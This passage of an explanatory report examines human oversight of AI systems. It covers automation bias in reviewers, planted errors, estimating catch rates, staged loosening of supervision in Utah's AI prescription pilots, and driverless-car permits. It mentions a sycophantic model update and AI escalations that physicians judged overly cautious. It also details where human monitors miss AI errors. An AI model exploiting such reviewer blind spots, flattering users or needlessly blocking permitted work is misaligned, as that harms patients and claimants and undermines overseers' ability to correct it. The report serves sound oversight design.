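The volunteers and radiologists in those experiments judged raw images. The insurer's reviewers also see the assistant's proposed payment, which exposes them to automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how physicians respond to correct and incorrect advice. They had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each, then showed them a language model's answers with cited sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. However, the model was right in about seven-eighths of the 736 decisions, so the average doesn't show how physicians responded when it was wrong.

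The table separates the two situations, using figures calculated from the published counts. It also includes two experiments that had no comparison without AI. In the first, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. 12 of the last 40 ratings were wrong. The second, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, was a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians received six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

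| Experiment | Right without AI | Right after correct advice | Right after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology, questions the model got right | 73% | 90% | |
| Dermatology, questions the model got wrong | 52% | | 34% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | | 80% | 20% |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | | 82% | 46% |
| Written cases, Pakistan | | 91% | about 62% |

The 62% is an estimate. Physicians who received the deliberate errors named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of the six cases, compared with 90.5% for physicians who did not. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the first group got about 62% of the three flawed cases right.

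The last column is, in effect, a catch rate, and every figure in it is below the 80% the insurer assumed. With the insurer's other settings unchanged, 31 of the 50 failures would get through at a catch rate of 62% and 39 at 34%, compared with 25 at 80%. The insurer shouldn't simply adopt these figures, because the dermatologists found the questions behind the 34% hard even without AI, and working out the right payee from a policy and a will may be easier.

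Sources can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In the dermatology experiment, physicians whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice in 31 of 48 decisions. They kept it in 8 of 23 decisions when they thought at least one cited source supported the model, and in 23 of 25 when they thought none did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random. Still, an assistant that quotes a real policy clause to justify a payment to the wrong person could be harder to correct than one that gives no reason. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports more generally that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

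Expertise helps reviewers catch errors, but unevenly. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. The insurer would probably assign routine reviews to junior staff, who are most likely to follow the assistant.

Some evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assessment. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, so the physicians apparently weren't copying the assessments. But the comparison didn't measure whether they noticed when an assessment was wrong.

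### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, and never predicted her path correctly. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second at that point, partly to let the operator take control.

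The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again with about one second left. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The operator had completed a three-week course, which included practice with jaywalking pedestrians, and had since supervised the car on this route 73 times, so lack of training doesn't explain the failure. As far as the investigators could tell, she wasn't tired either, and she had been driving for about 45 minutes. Earlier that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road and nothing had happened. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency" and cited research showing that people detect failures less well in systems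 that seldom fail.

The board found that Uber's management had contributed to the crash. About five months earlier, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found from the recordings that 18 operators had broken the rule against using phones. The investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off in self-driving mode because its radar could interfere with Uber's. In Volvo's later simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

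One crash isn't enough to estimate how often reviewers catch errors, and an insurer's reviewer has minutes to decide, while the operator had seconds to react. The crash is more useful for showing what happens without escalation. The car's changing classifications were a sign of uncertainty, yet nothing on the operator's screen alerted her. She had to watch everything, much like a reviewer who approves one correct payment after another in the first stage of live operation.

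When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. The NTSB concluded that these changes began to address the problem. An office could measure how long reviewers keep a file open and which documents they read, though a reviewer can keep a file open without thinking about it.

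### Escalation and hidden answers

Escalation should help reviewers because it raises the share of errors among the cases they see. How much it helps depends on how common the errors were to begin with. In the hospital-record audits in *READY or Not*, 45% of the cases that Claude Sonnet 5 escalated were wrong, so the low-prevalence effect would hardly matter. The insurer's escalation raises the share of wrong outputs sixfold, from 0.05% to 0.3%, but that is only the normal prevalence of cancer in the hospital where Evans and colleagues did their experiment.

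This argument comes from experiments on visual search. The audits don't test it, because their reviewers were hypothetical. The argument is much stronger once the insurer knows about the fault, because a fixed rule can then send all heirs' claims to a reviewer with a note that the assistant gets them wrong.

The insurer could also hide the assistant's answer on escalated claims. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a similar approach on clinicians' decisions about treating acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 50% of the time when they saw wrong AI predictions and 55% when the system withheld those predictions. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the improvement is uncertain. Clinicians also became more likely to leave patients untreated when a prediction was withheld, perhaps because they took its absence as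 a sign that nothing was wrong. An insurer that hides the answer should therefore tell reviewers why the claim has reached them.

### Planted errors

A planted error is a case with a known mistake that the operator mixes into the reviewers' normal work. Airports do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Many countries require it, and airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too much (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). The planted images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make them easier to spot than real weapons.

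Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find the real ones. Students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. In one condition, the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T, and afterwards showed the students where it was. The students then found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. In a later version with two possible targets, T and O, planting targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%.

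The benefit extended only to the kinds of target the researchers planted. When every planted display contained the same letter, the students got no better at detecting the other one. Eye-tracking suggested that they were looking harder for shapes like the planted ones. An insurer can only plant errors it has thought of. If it plants wrong amounts and duplicate payments, its reviewers may well catch more of those but find heirs' claims as hard to notice as before.

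The evidence on planted targets is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted targets didn't improve detection beyond what two readers achieved. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, of the seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection. Those bursts also increased false alarms, which for the insurer would mean delayed payments to people who are owed money. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger low-prevalence effect when people learned after every case whether they had been right, presumably because most of those messages confirmed that there was nothing to find. An insurer should probably give reviewers feedback on planted errors but not on each correct approval.

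The insurer can also use planted errors to measure the catch rate. The reviewers' normal record omits the errors they missed, but the insurer knows how many errors it planted. If reviewers catch 48 of 60, the estimated catch rate is 80%, plus or minus about 10 percentage points. Adding 60 planted errors to the month's 14,500 reviews would take two hours of staff time and raise the share of reviews that contain an error from about 0.2% to 0.6%. Raising it to 10%, as in the student experiments, would take almost 1,600 planted errors and more than 50 hours.

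The estimate applies to errors like the planted ones. The insurer also has to keep planted errors out of the payment system, just as Evans and colleagues kept their fictitious patients out of official reports. None of their radiologists reported recognising a planted case. The trial in Pakistan planted errors in an AI's advice to measure automation bias, but the evidence that regularly planted errors keep reviewers alert comes from research on visual search.

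### Judging the case first

The insurer could have the reviewer name the payee before seeing the assistant's answer, rather than asking whether the assistant's payment is correct. Software would then compare the two names. This prevents the assistant's answer from influencing the reviewer's first judgement, and the reviewer can't simply click "approve". It also takes longer, because the reviewer has to repeat the assistant's work.

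The dermatology experiment used this order, and it only partly protected the physicians. Even after committing to an answer, they abandoned about a third of their correct answers when they saw wrong advice. The insurer could avoid this by sending disagreements to a second person, with both answers unlabelled, instead of asking the first reviewer to reconsider.

In a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. That supports using AI in either order, but an operator can't tell from overall diagnostic accuracy how often physicians corrected the AI's errors. A reviewer's judgement before seeing the AI's is most valuable as a measurement, because it records what the reviewer would have done alone.

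Another approach is to show a warning next to the AI's answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians, who saw six cases with ChatGPT's advice. In three cases, the advice contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's typical accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three different language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But other models may easily spot errors that researchers have inserted. If they make the same mistake about heirs as the assistant, the reviewer will see a green light next to the wrong payee.

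### Workload

Tired or hurried reviewers presumably miss more errors, but the evidence for specific limits on workload is indirect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) recorded how often 60 people's attention drifted as they searched for rare or common targets, and attributed most misses of rare targets to that drift. This suggests that short sessions and varied work might help, though the experiment tested neither.

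Uber let its operators drive for at most ten hours and required a break after four and a half. The operator in Tempe had been driving for less than an hour when the crash happened, so a stricter limit on driving time would probably not have prevented it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. If approving a claim takes one click but changing the payee takes a form and a supervisor's signature, the insurer discourages the corrections it pays reviewers to make. Making the two equally easy would cost little. The insurer should also avoid judging reviewers by the number of claims they finish, since that rewards quick approvals.

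### When experts disagree about the right answer

Measuring a catch rate requires someone to decide which outputs were wrong. Evans and colleagues could use biopsies, but for many decisions, including some prescription renewals like those in Utah's pilot, no later event shows whether the decision was right. Evans and colleagues report that even in cancer screening, estimates of missed cancers range from 10% to 35%, depending on whether the experts who re-read an old mammogram know that the woman later had cancer. An insurer's experts should therefore judge each claim without knowing what the assistant decided, what the reviewer did or whether anyone complained.

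With rare errors, a single expert is a poor standard. Suppose an expert re-examines the insurer's 10,000 escalated claims, recognises 90% of the 30 wrong outputs and mistakenly objects to 1% of the right ones. The expert's list of errors then contains 27 real ones and about 100 false ones. In general, if a share q of the listed errors are real, and reviewers object to a share f of right outputs, the measured catch rate is

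q·r + (1 − q)·f

Here q is about 21%. If r is 80% and f is 1%, the measured catch rate is only 18%. The reviewers were right to approve nearly all of the payments that appear to be misses.

Requiring two experts to agree largely fixes this. If their mistakes are independent, their lists will have about 24 real errors and only one false one in common, and the measured catch rate rises to 77%. The experts need to judge separately, because in a discussion one can adopt the other's mistake.

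When a panel remains split on some cases, the reviewers' catch rate should be reported as a range. Suppose the experts agree that 30 outputs were wrong and disagree about another 10. The reviewers objected to 24 of the 30 and 3 of the 10. Their catch rate is 80% if the disputed outputs were all right, and 27 out of 40, or 68%, if they were all wrong. If a decision to reduce supervision depends on where the true rate falls in that range, the insurer needs clearer rules for claims like the disputed ones before it collects more data.

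The insurer can also estimate the catch rate by having two reviewers check the same claims independently. Suppose Anna finds 24 errors, Ben finds 20, and 16 are on both lists. Anna found 16 of Ben's 20, so her catch rate is about 80%. Ben found 16 of Anna's 24, so his is about 67%. Dividing 24 × 20 by 16 gives an estimated 30 errors in total, of which the two together found 28. Experts only have to examine those 28 claims instead of all 10,000. The method assumes that an error Anna misses is no harder than average for Ben. If both have the same mistaken belief about who inherits, neither will list the claims it affects, and both catch rates will be overestimated.

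## Loosening supervision in stages

The insurer's managers have to use the record of reviewed claims to decide when people can start reviewing less. Most plans use three kinds of stage. In an approval stage, a person approves each output before it takes effect. In a later-review stage, outputs take effect at once and a person checks each one afterwards. In a sampling stage, outputs take effect at once and people check only some of them. In all three stages, cases that the system escalates wait for a person.

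Shadow running and limited release are easy to confuse with these arrangements. In shadow running, the system processes real cases, but its outputs have no effect because people still make every decision. In a limited release, the system acts on its own for a small group of users and nobody reviews individual outputs.

| Arrangement | When outputs take effect | Outputs people review | If the output is wrong |
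|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Never | All or some, by comparison with a human decision | No one is affected |
| Approval | After a person agrees | All | A reviewer can stop it |
| Later review | At once | All | A reviewer can try to undo it |
| Sampling | At once | Some | It usually stands |
| Limited release | At once | None | It stands unless someone complains |

Shadow running gives the cleanest comparison, because the clerk settles the claim without seeing the assistant's answer and can't be swayed by it. But it can't show how claimants behave once the assistant is settling claims. A limited release does, and it caps how many people an error can reach, but it adds no scrutiny. OpenAI's sycophantic update had good results in its limited release.

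Reviewing decisions after they take effect, instead of approving them beforehand, gets claimants their money sooner but exposes them to errors that a reviewer would have stopped. People still read every case, so reviewing time doesn't fall until they move to checking only a sample.

### How far a clean record can carry the next step

Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini worked out when past safe operation justifies limited further operation, and called the process confidence bootstrapping. Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises the method as giving a guaranteed minimum chance of running without failure over a limited future period, the "confidence horizon". The operator keeps the early periods short to contain the risk, and the growing record of safe operation then justifies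 longer ones.

The reasoning resembles the conservative Bayesian inference that Zhao and colleagues applied to road testing. Suppose an assessor is justifiably 90% confident that a system has no dangerous fault, but knows nothing about how often it would fail if it had one. The system has handled 1,000 cases without a failure. What is the chance that it will handle the next 1,000 without one?

The answer depends on the unknown failure rate, so the assessor looks for the rate that gives the worst answer. A very common fault would have shown up in the first 1,000 cases, and a very rare one probably won't show up in the next 1,000 either. The most troublesome fault lies in between, at about 1 case in 1,390. A system with that fault has a 48.7% chance of surviving 1,000 cases and a 23.7% chance of surviving 2,000. The chance of a clean first 1,000 was therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487, or 94.9%, and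 the chance of a clean 2,000 was 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.237, or 92.4%. Dividing the second by the first gives 97.4%. In general, with confidence q, failure rate p, n past cases and m future ones, the assessor finds the p that minimises

[q + (1 − q)·(1 − p)^(n+m)] / [q + (1 − q)·(1 − p)^n]

The result depends only on q and on how long the next period is compared with the record.

| Justified confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Next period a tenth as long as the record | Equally long | Ten times as long |
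|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.4% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 99% | 99.96% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who had no useful prior belief about the system, could expect only a 50% chance that it would run without failure for a second period as long as the first. Even a weak reason to trust the system raises that chance to 83%.

The table also shows why the steps have to be small. An operator with 90% confidence who wants at most a 1% chance of a failure in the next stage can extend the record by about 29%. At that pace, going from 1,000 cases to 100,000 takes about 18 stages. An operator who accepts a 2.6% chance at each stage can double the record each time and needs seven stages.

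The weak point is the starting confidence. Nobody could honestly claim 90% confidence that a language model handling insurance claims has no faults at all, and the insurer's assistant does have one. That confidence is more plausible for a narrow danger that a simple rule blocks, such as a payment to someone the policy doesn't name. The assessor could instead use a low failure rate as the target, but then the guarantee is weaker. An assistant with a failure rate of one in 20,000 claims has about a 5% chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000, however good its record.

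The method also assumes that the next period resembles the last one. A large operator can break this assumption by moving too fast. At 100,000 claims a month, the insurer reaches 1,000 in a little over seven hours, all from the same day. A condition for moving to the next stage should therefore set a minimum time as well as a minimum number of cases.

### When to go back

A rule for returning to closer supervision needs as much thought as a rule for relaxing it. Going back after any error wouldn't work for the insurer in the running example, because its random checks turn up at least one error in 56% of months. It would be back in an earlier stage most of the time even though nothing had changed.

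Suppose the system returns to closer supervision only when a month's random checks turn up three or more errors. At the normal error rate, this happens in about 4% of months, or once every two years. If confident errors rise tenfold, the rule is almost certain to trigger within the month. If they double, it triggers in only 21% of months, so a modest deterioration could continue for some time before supervision is tightened.

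Counting errors is more useful when they have no obvious common cause. When reviewers find a misdirected payment and understand its cause, the insurer can require approval again for that kind of claim and leave the rest unchanged. A single dangerous prescription can be enough to justify the same step.

### What an update does to the record

A repair, a new version of the underlying model or a changed instruction can make the system behave differently from the one people reviewed. Restarting the count after each change is safe but throws away evidence, and an operator who updates every month may never finish a stage.

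Salako and Muhammad describe recent work in which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a system's safe operation before a change as evidence that it is safe afterwards, assuming the change was an improvement. A related paper combines this evidence with prior confidence that the system has no faults. The combination helps most when there is little data from after the change.

Much depends on the assumption that updates do not make the system worse. Suppose a system has handled 10,000 cases without a failure and the assessor starts from 90% confidence, as before. The chance that the next 1,000 cases will also be free of failures is then at least 99.6%. If the supplier updates the model and the assessor is 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old, that minimum falls to 95% of 99.6%, or 94.6%. The maximum chance of a failure therefore rises from 0.4% to 5.4%. Nearly all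 of that 5.4% comes from uncertainty about the update, so a longer record for the old version would hardly reduce it.

Running the new version through 1,000 cases in an approval stage would do more. If the assessor has the same 90% confidence in the new version and finds no failure, the chance of no failure in the next 1,000 cases is at least 97.4%, without relying on the old record. The insurer would spend about 33 hours reviewing.

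Replaying old claims through both versions can work even better. When the two versions give the same result, the new one is wrong only if the old one was, so its failure rate is at most the old rate plus the share of claims on which they differ. If the insurer runs both versions on a month's 100,000 claims and they disagree on the payee or the amount in 300, staff can read those 300 in ten hours. This works well for paper claims but less well for a system that interviews people, because a new version may ask different questions and nobody knows how the old patients would have answered them.

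### Records that leave out what went wrong

Salako and Muhammad study failure records that contain too little detail. They consider software in a self-driving car that either allows the car's planned move or intervenes. The software can fail by blocking a safe move or allowing a dangerous one, but some logs record only that a failure occurred. They found that conclusions from such data can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

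The missing detail could matter in an insurance office. Two assistants might each make three mistakes in 300 claims, one by escalating three claims it could have paid and the other by paying three people who were owed nothing. Both would have a record of "three errors in 300", so an insurer that expected a few needless escalations might mistake the second assistant for the first.

Supervision can hide whether a decision was right. When the car's software allows a move, the next few seconds show whether it was safe. But when the software intervenes and the outcome is safe, engineers have to reconstruct what would otherwise have happened to tell whether the intervention was necessary. Similarly, when a physician blocks a prescription, no one learns whether it would have harmed the patient. An approval stage in which no patient is harmed may also reflect good physicians rather than a good AI,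 so the AI should be judged by the outputs physicians had to stop.

Salako and Muhammad suggest logging each decision with the software version, the inputs and the operating conditions where practicable. An operator can then separate cases from before and after an update, or count only the cases that resemble a proposed extension.

### Utah's plan for prescription renewals

Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic is the clearest public example of a plan to loosen supervision of a language-model system in stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the company signed the agreement in October 2025, and the service started around the turn of the year. It renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label, and the system checks the details against Surescripts, a national prescription database. It then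 asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health before it recommends a renewal or passes the patient to a physician.

Escalation happens automatically in several situations:

- The case is more complex than preset safety limits allow.
- Pieces of information conflict, for example because the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose.
- The patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine.

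Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. These triggers are closer to fixed rules than to the confidence threshold in the insurer's example. The agreement gives no numerical value for the safety limits.

Physicians approve the renewals for the first 250 patients, review all renewals for the next 1,000 after the fact, and then check 5–10% each month. The agreement names the measures that count at each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no value the system has to reach. To tighten supervision again, the office can demand a plan to correct a problem, and it can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

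If the first stage had no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.2%. If the second stage also had none, the bound would fall to 0.30%, or about 1 in 330. These bounds apply to the average renewal, and the bounds for individual drugs would be much looser. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the number of drugs at 192, so if demand is spread evenly, the first 250 patients would come to 1.3 per drug. One case without a failure rules out only failure rates above 95%. Even after all 1,250 patients, each drug would have only six or seven cases, and a drug with no failures could still have a failure rate of 37%.

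Renewals won't be spread evenly across the 192 drugs, so common blood-pressure pills will have a decent record and some drugs will have none. A drug that accounts for 1 renewal in 2,000 has a 12% chance of appearing among the first 250 and a 46% chance of appearing among the first 1,250. Some evidence carries over between similar drugs, since an AI that handles one cholesterol pill correctly will probably handle the next one correctly too. That argument is weaker for a blood thinner, where the relevant question is whether the patient has started to bleed.

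### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results for the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review these agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two agreed with the AI in 97% of cases. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of requests. Physicians judged 69% of those escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

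The published accounts of the state's data sheet give only percentages, not the number of cases. These accounts are Fierce Healthcare's, which calls the sample small, TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, and the passages quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026). The pilot was still in its first stage after seven months. If it followed the plan, it had covered at most about 250 patients by then. The number of cases could be higher, because some patients renewed several prescriptions and the state may have extended the stage.

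Suppose the results cover 250 requests. In that case, the AI recommended 180 renewals. The first physician queried 16 of them, and both physicians queried about 5. Five in 180 is 2.8%, but with so few cases the upper bound on the true rate is nearly 6%. A queried renewal isn't necessarily an error, since it can be harmless even when a careful doctor would have wanted a blood test first.

The 97% agreement rate is generous because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, which could raise the rate but never lower it. Reviewing these cases makes sense, since most objections to a mostly correct system are probably false alarms, but it also removes some real errors from the count. If each physician independently recognises 80% of unsuitable renewals, both will object to only 64% of them.

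A deeper limitation is that physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient has developed kidney disease and doesn't mention it, the AI and both physicians can make the same mistake. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that a full health record may contain but the Surescripts data do not reliably show: recent laboratory results, new diagnoses, a pregnancy, or a doctor's decision to stop the drug. Neither the 91% nor the 97% measures such errors. The insurer's graders had the same problem when their checklist left out the payee.

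The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. In March 2026, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, criticised the lack of any plan for an independent evaluation, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from the university's Freeman Spogli Institute. Utah has since begun one. Utah officials also report in *Healthcare AI*, their slides for the medical board, that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another and that the disagreements generally carried mild risk.

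After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. That is reassuring about the pilot but is little evidence of how safe the AI is alone, since a physician had to authorise every prescription. The risk ratings of the disagreements, which went no higher than "minor-to-moderate", are more informative.

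Escalations that physicians found overly cautious make up almost 9% of all requests. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more, but the state wrote in its data sheet that it was in no hurry. If the AI approved all of these cases, about 11% of its renewals would be of a kind absent from the record of approved renewals so far. A looser trigger would probably also let through some cases that physicians thought it right to escalate. The company could tune the trigger during the approval stage, when a physician still sees the result before the pharmacy does.

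### The medical board's objections

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state, in a letter signed by eleven members, to suspend the pilot immediately. The members objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because the physician has to check whether the drug is still suitable given its dose, its side effects and the patient's other medicines. Patients who skip this check, they said, may stay on outdated treatment for years.

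The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It said the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was approving every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. It also invited the board to review the data, including how often physicians agreed with the AI. A joint working group followed.

The reply answers the call for immediate suspension well, but it doesn't settle whether agreement with the AI in the first stage would justify fewer checks in the second. The board's clinical objection matters most on that question. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Alan Smith, the board's chair, says that patients' medical situations have often changed when he sees them after six months. If the AI's questions don't reveal such changes, a physician who reads only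 the AI's notes won't find them either.

The state responded to some of the clinical concerns. In the May memorandum, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For three drugs that affect clotting, it proposed asking patients about bleeding before every renewal and having a physician take over if they answered yes to any question. The first supply would last 30 days, and a physician would see the patient at around day 90. The office also wanted Doctronic to encourage patients to share their health records or have a free video appointment, but it rejected requiring either because many of the patients who stand to gain most have no regular doctor.

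Removing a drug leaves the evidence for the others intact. Extra questions about bleeding can probably only make renewals of those three drugs safer, provided that patients answer honestly. Access to health records gives the AI new material to interpret, and the first patients' results don't show how well it does that. Doctronic also plans regular updates and training on clinical outcomes, but its plan doesn't specify which updates restart the count of patients. Mello has warned that a supplier may be able to change a tool significantly after adoption with less scrutiny than the original received.

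The office conceded in the memorandum that nobody knows how the people who choose to use the service differ from other patients. Early users might be unusually healthy or have unusually poor access to doctors. A successful first stage supports a second one with similar patients and the same drugs. It gives much less support for adding injectable drugs or new antibiotic prescriptions, as the company hopes to do.

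### Did the second stage change?

Accounts of what comes after the approval stage differ. Under the signed plan, physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, reported that Oskowitz described a different plan in January 2026, with an approval stage of 250 renewals for each category of medicine, followed by a random check of 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* describes an approval stage of 250 refills in total, followed by a 10% sample and then random sampling. Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare again described the second stage as a 10% sample.

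The state's April letter, however, matches the signed plan. The state told the board that clinicians have to review prescriptions soon after the AI issues them in the second stage. The agreement allows the office's director to amend the plan in writing, but nothing in the state's letter suggests an amendment. The company may have been describing the later stages loosely. The state should clear this up before the second stage starts, because the difference is large. Full review of 1,000 patients could rule out a failure rate above 0.30%, while a 10% sample would cover 100 of them and could rule out only a rate above 3.0%.

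Oskowitz's version of the approval stage would be stricter than the signed one and would take far longer. Doctronic's list sorts its drugs into about nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health medicines. If these are the categories he meant, the approval stage would cover about 2,250 renewals, and a clean record would give a bound of 1.2% for each class. If the first 250 patients took seven months, even the 1,000 in the signed plan would take more than two years at the same pace, but the agreement lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more.

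### Two other pilots in Utah

A second company, Legion, has a renewal pilot with numerical conditions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out, and must agree with more than 98% of the AI's decisions. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and must agree with more than 99%. Review then moves to monthly random samples.

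Agreement on more than 98% of 250 decisions allows at most 4 disagreements, and agreement on more than 99% of 1,000 allows at most 9. A system that only just passes the second test could still have a long-run disagreement rate of up to 1.6%. This test separates good systems from poor ones reasonably well. A system whose decisions physicians would disagree with 0.5% of the time in the long run has a 97% chance of passing, and one with a 2% disagreement rate has less than a 1% chance.

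Doctronic's 91% would fail Legion's first condition, and so would its 97%. That doesn't mean Doctronic's system is worse, because the patients and the definitions of agreement may differ. If physicians agree with each other only about nine times in ten, as Utah's slides imply, an AI as good as a physician would also fail. An agreement threshold should therefore account for how often two physicians agree on the same cases. It should also come with a separate limit on dangerous errors, because Legion's AI would score 99.1% whether physicians disagreed with it over nine fatal drug interactions or nine requests for a blood test.

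Nolla Health's acne pilot, which Utah approved in October 2026, goes further than either because the AI issues first prescriptions. Bruce (2026) describes three stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. If the first 100 contain no failure, the bound is 3.0%. If the next 400 also contain none, the bound for the second stage would be 0.75%.

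These records are weaker than Doctronic's, and the task looks harder. But Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Several hundred patients should include many for each treatment, and a wrong cream usually does less harm than a wrong heart drug. Narrowing what a system may do can do more than adding patients to make a small record sufficient. Under Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's 12 months also start when the product becomes available. Doctronic's started when it signed its agreement, so it lost over two months before its first patient.

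### California's driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has used stages for longer. A company first needs a permit to test its cars with a safety driver, then one to test them without a driver, and then one to deploy them for public use. A safety driver resembles a reviewer in an approval stage, except that the driver has to notice the error and step in within seconds. Driverless testing removes that person, which makes it a much bigger step than Utah's move from approval to later review.

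The department's 2025 draft rules proposed a minimum of 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks at each testing step. If a car completes 50,000 miles without a crash, the rule of three puts its crash rate at no more than about one per 17,000 miles. Human drivers have one reported crash per 526,000 miles, by the figures in Kalra and Paddock's report, so the car could still be crashing about 30 times as often. Even after 500,000 miles without a crash, the rate could still be three times that of human drivers. Distances like these can reveal a bad system, but the case for removing the driver has to rest mostly on other evidence.

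| Programme | Condition for less supervision | Highest rate a record that just meets it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, approval | 250 patients, no published pass mark | 1.2% if clean |
| Doctronic, later review | 1,000 patients, no published pass mark | 0.30% if clean |
| Legion, approval | Over 98% agreement on 250 requests | 3.6% disagreement |
| Legion, later review | Over 99% agreement on 1,000 requests | 1.6% disagreement |
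| Nolla, approval | 100 patients | 3.0% if clean |
| Nolla, later review | 400 more patients | 0.75% if clean |
| California cars, each testing step | 50,000 miles in the 2025 draft | One crash per 17,000 miles if clean |

California has also moved a company back to an earlier stage after a single event, regardless of how many miles its cars had driven. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, the department suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. It left the permit for testing with a safety driver in force, so Cruise could return to that stage.
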